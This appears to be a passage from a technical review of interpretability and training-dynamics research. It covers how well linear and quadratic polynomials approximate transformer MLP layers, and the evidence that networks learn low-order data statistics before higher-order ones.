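A high overall R² can also hide a poor fit to most of a layer's outputs, so it isn't enough to decide whether a polynomial is good enough to interpret. In GPT-2's layer 2, one output direction varies so much more than the others that it accounts for most of the total variance. The linear fit captures that direction almost perfectly, but its median R² across the 768 individual outputs is only 0.16.

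Whipp tested two layers of the larger TinyLlama and found a linear R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, but treats this result as a rough indication.

Another way to test linearity is to replace a layer with its best linear fit and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) did this for one MLP layer at a time in six models. The table gives the smallest and largest increases in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, among the layers tested.

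| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

In Pythia-2.8B, the linear replacement did the most damage at the first layer, where it ruined the model. In GPT-2 Large, it reduced performance by no more than 3.7% at any layer.

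If replacing a layer with a linear approximation raises perplexity only slightly, that doesn't prove the layer is nearly linear, because its output may be small compared with the residual stream it joins. A high R² doesn't guarantee a small increase in perplexity either. In layer 0 of llama-160m, Whipp found that a linear replacement with an R² of 0.96 raised perplexity by 76 points from about 41.

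Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured whole transformer blocks, including attention as well as the MLP, so the figures aren't comparable with Whipp's. The linear R² was about 0.95 throughout GPT-2, while in Mistral 7B it rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. When Salfati replaced five blocks one after another, the R² of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60, because each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks. A polynomial that describes a layer well in the original model may therefore stop describing it well after an edit to an earlier layer.

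### Whether quadratic terms help

These results leave plenty of nonlinear behaviour that a quadratic could explain, but when Whipp added a small quadratic term to each layer's linear fit, it usually improved the fit only slightly. The term consisted of 16 products, each multiplying two weighted sums of the inputs. Across the 36 layers of the three small models, the median gain in R² was less than 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gains were not larger in layers that were more nonlinear.

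In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) subtracted the best linear fit from the output of GPT-2's MLP layers and tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree 2 to 7. The polynomials explained at most 6% of the remainder in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. By comparison, for a single ReLU with a centred Gaussian pre-activation, a quadratic explains 88% of what the best linear fit leaves over. Balogh used only the 10% of tokens with the largest remainders, which are likely to be the hardest cases. But dividing the layer 9 tokens into clusters and fitting a separate polynomial to each didn't help. Polynomials did better on paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic explained 45% of the remainder.

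Balogh attributes the poor fits to neurons that work like switches. One neuron in layer 11 was active on 11% of all tokens, but on 81% of the most nonlinear tokens and only 0.4% of the most linear ones. Low-degree polynomials fit such rarely active neurons badly even with Gaussian inputs, as the figures for single ReLUs above show.

These results are discouraging for the proposal, but neither paper tested the full quadratic that Belrose and Rigg have in mind. Whipp's term had 16 products, while an MLP layer in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, each of which can add its own square to the quadratic. Whipp's reported gains are therefore a lower limit on what a quadratic could achieve. Whipp also fitted a small ordinary network with 768 GELU neurons. In GPT-2's layer 10, the R² was 0.736 for the linear fit, 0.746 with the quadratic term and 0.768 for the small network. The small network used the same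 activation function as the original layer but explained little of the variance that the linear fit left unexplained, which suggests that the small size of the replacements was at least part of the problem.

Balogh reduced the 768 inputs to 50 principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most. These contain over 95% of the variance, but the layer may depend on the directions left out. Salfati kept only the top 64 components of the residual stream in the middle blocks of GPT-2. Those components hold about 99% of the variance, yet perplexity rose from 47 to 524. Balogh did no better with 100 components, but that still leaves out 668 dimensions.

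These restrictions have a practical reason. A full quadratic in 768 inputs has 295,296 squares and products for each output, and an ordinary regression can't determine that many coefficients from the roughly 15,000 tokens per layer in Whipp's survey. Belrose and Rigg's formulas avoid this problem because, for a single Gaussian, they need only the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs. One could calculate the full quadratic for each MLP layer in GPT-2 and measure its R² on real text, but none of these papers did so.

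Quadratic terms may also matter even when they barely raise R². In layer 0 of llama-160m, Whipp's 16 products raised R² by only 0.002, but they reduced the increase in perplexity caused by the replacement from 76 points to 43.

### Gaussian inputs and real text

A quadratic calculated from the formulas would still assume Gaussian inputs. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, tested how much this assumption leaves out. He took a middle MLP layer from each of three language models, Pythia-70M, Gemma-270M and Pythia-410M, and trained smaller networks to imitate it. Some were ordinary MLPs, and others were mixtures of experts, which use only a few neurons from a large pool for each input.

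On the inputs the layers receive when the models process text, the mixtures of experts did better than ordinary MLPs with the same number of active neurons. In some cases they matched an ordinary MLP with eight times as many. Boix-Adsera then repeated the experiment using Gaussian inputs of the same mean and covariance, and the advantage almost disappeared.

The layer's weights were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from properties of the real inputs that their mean and covariance don't capture. A polynomial calculated from the formulas would miss those properties too. On MNIST, the mixture of ten Gaussians reduces this problem because each digit class has its own mean and covariance. Text has no comparable set of labelled classes, so anyone using a mixture for a language model would first have to decide how to divide the inputs.

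## Whether networks learn linear functions before quadratic ones

Belrose and Rigg also used the polynomials to study training. If a network starts out nearly linear and becomes more complicated, a linear approximant should fit it better early in training than later. They hoped to use this to test the distributional simplicity bias (DSB), the hypothesis that networks first use low-order moments of their data, such as means and covariances, and only later use higher-order ones.

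### Moments and polynomial degree

This test combines two different claims, one about which moments of the data affect the network's answers and the other about what degree of polynomial the function the network computes resembles.

The two are linked because the average of a polynomial of degree k depends only on moments up to order k. With one input,

E[a + bx + cx²] = a + bE[x] + cE[x²]

If x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, it has mean 0 and variance 1, just like a standard Gaussian. Every quadratic ax² + bx + c therefore has the same average, a + c, under both distributions. The average of x⁴ is 1 for the ±1 variable and 3 for the Gaussian, so the average of a degree-four polynomial can differ between them. Similarly, if a digit classifier were exactly quadratic, its average scores for images of a 3 would depend only on the mean and covariance of those images.

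Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, proved a related result for classifiers. If all classes have the same moments up to order N, no polynomial classifier of degree N can do better under standard loss functions than one that ignores its input.

But Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) point out in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that neither claim implies the other. They trained a single neuron to separate two classes of points. The neuron's decision boundary is a straight line throughout training, so the function never becomes more complex in that sense. However, the line's direction depended at first only on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

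A classifier can also use nothing from the data except the class means and still be far from linear. Suppose it outputs 1 when w·x is positive and −1 otherwise, where w points from one class mean to the other. If w·x is a standard Gaussian variable, the best linear function explains only 64% of the variance in the output, and quadratic terms add nothing.

### The earlier evidence

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained networks on two-class tasks, such as telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of it. On one task using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it accounted for 80% at the end of this early phase, compared with 31% for an equally successful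 random classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the network's decision boundary may still be complicated, because their measure only requires the linear classifier to agree with the network on most inputs.

Refinetti and colleagues proposed the DSB in 2023. They made several substitutes for the CIFAR-10 training set, trained the same image classifier on each from the same starting weights, and tested every version on real photographs. One substitute was sampled from ten Gaussians that matched only the mean and covariance of each class. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on it was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on two more realistic substitutes, made with image generators, were as accurate for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The higher-order structure of real photographs therefore made no difference to accuracy at first, then mattered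 more and more.

A year later, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real data and testing on altered data. They motivated the DSB with a Taylor expansion of the network's loss L around the mean input μ:

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ (∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) + higher-order terms

The term of order n contains the nth-order moments and a factor of 1/n!, which shrinks quickly as n grows. They argue that the higher-order terms therefore matter little at the start of training and become important, roughly in order, as the derivatives change. The argument is informal, since nothing guarantees that the derivatives will behave this way.

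They also proposed two criteria for a network that uses moments only up to order k:

- If one gives images of class A the first k moments of class B, the network should classify them as B.
- If one removes all information beyond the first k moments, the network should do no worse.

To test the first criterion, Belrose and colleagues applied a linear map that gives one class the mean and covariance of another while changing the images as little as possible. After 1,024 training steps, ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, assigned over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the new class. Random guessing would give 10%, and a network unaffected by the edit would score well below that because it would keep assigning the images to their original class.

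For the second criterion, they generated images that matched chosen moments of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower level, on images that matched only the first-order statistics than on images that also matched the covariances. Later in training, the networks' accuracy on the synthetic images fell substantially, often to below chance.

MNIST showed very little of this later decline. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the first two moments of the digits are enough to generate realistic images.

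They extended the idea to text by proving that the moments of a text dataset correspond to its n-gram frequencies, or how often tokens occur together. If each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, the product of two entries is 1 only when both tokens are present, so its average is the frequency of the pair. They then tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) or of adjacent pairs (bigrams). The loss reached its lowest point on unigram text before it did on bigram text, with both lows between about 64 and 256 training steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024. After that they fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

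Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied interactions among more than two tokens in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They trained a transformer to fill in missing words and tested it on artificial texts in which only limited numbers of tokens interacted. The losses on these texts were similar for about the first 20 passes through the training data. The loss on texts with only low-order interactions stopped improving after about 60 passes, while the loss on texts with high-order interactions kept falling.

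### The prediction and the result

Belrose and Rigg predicted that the R² of the linear approximant would start high and fall almost steadily during training, and that the R² of the quadratic approximant would also begin to fall at some later point. They tested this on the saved copies of their MNIST network, using samples from the mixture of digit Gaussians.

The linear FVU (1 − R²) began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic FVU stayed nearly flat. Belrose and Rigg call this period a "quadratic phase", in which the network learns to use second-order information about its inputs. At 64 images per step, the rise began within roughly the first pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images.

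In the first few hundred steps, the FVU of both approximants fell, so the network was becoming simpler by this measure. Belrose and Rigg had not expected this, and they suggest that training may first remove noise left by the random starting weights. The effect disappeared when they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the approximant's probabilities for the ten digits differ from the network's. The linear KL divergence still rose sharply at the same time as the linear FVU.

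The two measures can disagree because FVU is relative to the variance of the network's output. Suppose the linear part of the output has a variance of 3 and the rest has a variance of 1, which gives a linear FVU of 0.25. If training triples the variance of the linear part and leaves the rest unchanged, the FVU falls to 0.10. The early fall in FVU may mean that the network was learning a linear function. That would fit the general idea of the DSB, although it contradicts the prediction that R² starts high and then falls.

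KL divergence, in contrast, depends on the size of the scores. When the scores are small, all ten digits get similar probabilities and the divergence is close to zero, even if the approximant fits badly. If the network's scores and the approximant's errors both grow tenfold from a small starting size, the divergence grows about a hundredfold while the FVU stays the same. The later rise in FVU is therefore better evidence than the rise in KL divergence that the function changed shape.

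### How far the result supports the prediction

The rise in linear FVU supports the first half of the prediction, but Belrose and Rigg did not clearly observe the second half. The quadratic approximant still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training, and its curve was noisy.

The quadratic curve may also be flat more because of ReLU than because of what the network learned. With Gaussian inputs, a quadratic fits many ReLUs well whatever the network has learned, and it even fits |y|, which has no linear part, fairly well. A ReLU layer can therefore become much less linear without becoming much harder for a quadratic to fit, so a flat curve doesn't show that the network was specifically learning quadratic features.

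The linear FVU began to rise during the 1,000-step warm-up, while the learning rate was still increasing, so the schedule may also have affected when the change began and how sharp it looked. But the FVU kept rising for about 3,000 steps after the warm-up ended.

Earlier experiments suggest that warm-up does not cause this order of learning. Belrose and colleagues trained versions of the two smallest Pythia models with a 14,300-step warm-up, which did not consistently change the shape of the n-gram curves. They also included an image classifier trained without any warm-up. Nakkiran and colleagues found early linear learning with plain stochastic gradient descent, including on their two-class version of MNIST. None of these experiments measured the R² of a polynomial, so they support the order of learning but not the exact curves that Belrose and Rigg report. Repeating the MNIST experiment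 with a constant learning rate would test the effect of warm-up more directly.

Belrose and Rigg trained only a single-hidden-layer network on one dataset, and they report no repeat runs from other random starts. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) gives some theoretical support for a wider pattern. In its simplified model of training, a network learns the parts of a target function one degree at a time, with the part of degree l learned at a time proportional to ε^(1/2l), where ε is a small constant. If ε is one millionth, the network learns the quadratic part at time 0.03 and the cubic part at time 0.1, approximately and ignoring constant factors. The result applies to idealised training and doesn't establish that a digit classifier behaves the same way.

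MNIST is also a poor dataset for detecting what comes after a quadratic phase. A Gaussian mixture describes the digits so well that networks trained on them need higher-order statistics less, and the effect on MNIST was only weak in the 2024 experiments.

The test inputs add to this problem because, within each digit class, the Gaussian samples contain no structure beyond means and covariances. A network might learn to recognise a higher-order feature of real strokes that rarely appears in the samples. The quadratic could then fit the network well on the samples but badly on real digits. Measuring R² on real digits at each stage of training would show whether this happened.

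Finally, the experiment measured polynomial degree, while "quadratic phase" refers to information in the data. One could test whether the network relied on covariances during this phase by giving the digits of one class the covariance of another and checking whether the network's answers changed, as Belrose and colleagues did with other networks.

### Removing simple information from the data

In February 2025, the same month as the polynomial paper, Quirke and Belrose instead removed low-order information from image datasets before training and measured how much harder the images became to learn. LEACE, an existing method, gives every class the same mean, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. QLEACE, which they introduced, also gives every class the same covariance, so no quadratic classifier can do better either.

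They measured difficulty by the area under the curve of validation loss against training-set size. A larger area means the network needs more data to learn. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 after they rescaled every pixel to have mean zero and variance one.

| Network | Original images | After LEACE | After QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (a small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
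| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (an image transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

LEACE consistently slowed learning in Quirke and Belrose's experiments, although the increase for ConvNeXt in this table is no larger than the variation between runs. Widening the networks did little to reduce the effect. This fits the DSB, but removing any useful information should slow learning somewhat, and Quirke and Belrose did not compare LEACE with removing a similar amount of higher-order information.

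QLEACE usually slowed learning in MLPs more than LEACE did. Swin and ConvNeXt also learned slowly from the edited images at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring", and it also occurred in two- and three-layer MLPs trained on CIFARNet, a larger set of photographs.

Backfiring happens because QLEACE transforms each class differently. Since the original pixel values all lie within the same range, the images lie inside a high-dimensional cube. QLEACE stretches and tilts this cube differently for each class, and the resulting shape reveals the label. The classes now have the same means and covariances, so a network can detect the shape only through higher-order statistics.

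The delay is consistent with the DSB. The networks took many passes to learn the new clue, even though it was strong enough to make the edited images easier to classify than the originals. But QLEACE also distorts the images, which may have contributed to the delay.

Quirke and Belrose tried a variant that applies the same transformation to every class and so can't leak the label. It first applies LEACE, then removes directions in which the class covariances differ strongly. This usually made learning easier than LEACE alone did, perhaps because removing those directions acted like data augmentation, which varies training images to help a network generalise. They advise caution with all the quadratic methods, which also change the data in other ways, so the experiments don't cleanly measure how much networks depend on covariances.

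### Later work and another explanation

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the distributional simplicity bias (DSB) as an established result. Other 2026 work extends the evidence about moments to new kinds of network and tries to explain the order of learning.

In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found the bias in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. They trained a model on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from real photographs and from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the photographs, so it had begun to use their higher-order structure. They saw the same progression on a dataset of faces.

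They also proved that a simplified model needs far more data to learn higher-order statistics than pairwise ones. With d inputs, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to d for pairwise statistics, and at least as fast as d³ for fourth-order statistics. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 1,000 inputs would need thousands of samples for the former and a billion for the latter. But if the pairwise and higher-order patterns are correlated, the number needed for fourth-order statistics also grows in proportion to d.

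In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) found that the size of the gap also depends on the data. They described images as sums of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In images of uniform textures, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations, and the phases contain the higher-order structure. They trained a small network to distinguish cotton from lace, and it relied on amplitudes first. Swapping the phases between the two classes made little difference early in training but hurt performance later. Their theory shows that learning from phases alone is very slow when the pixels are uncorrelated. Such learning is much faster when the amplitudes follow the pattern typical of natural images, even if the amplitudes don't help tell the classes apart.

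*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by an EleutherAI researcher, offers another possible explanation, which is that networks may favour the most frequent patterns in their training data, and in natural data those may happen to be simple. If so, training on a dataset where high-order patterns are frequent and low-order ones are rare could reverse the order of learning.

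Bardone and colleagues' theory suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation. Every sample in their artificial data contains both a pairwise and a higher-order pattern, so the two are equally frequent. But the model needs far more samples to learn the higher-order one. However, they proved this for a model with a single neuron, and frequency and simplicity are much harder to separate in ordinary networks trained on natural data.
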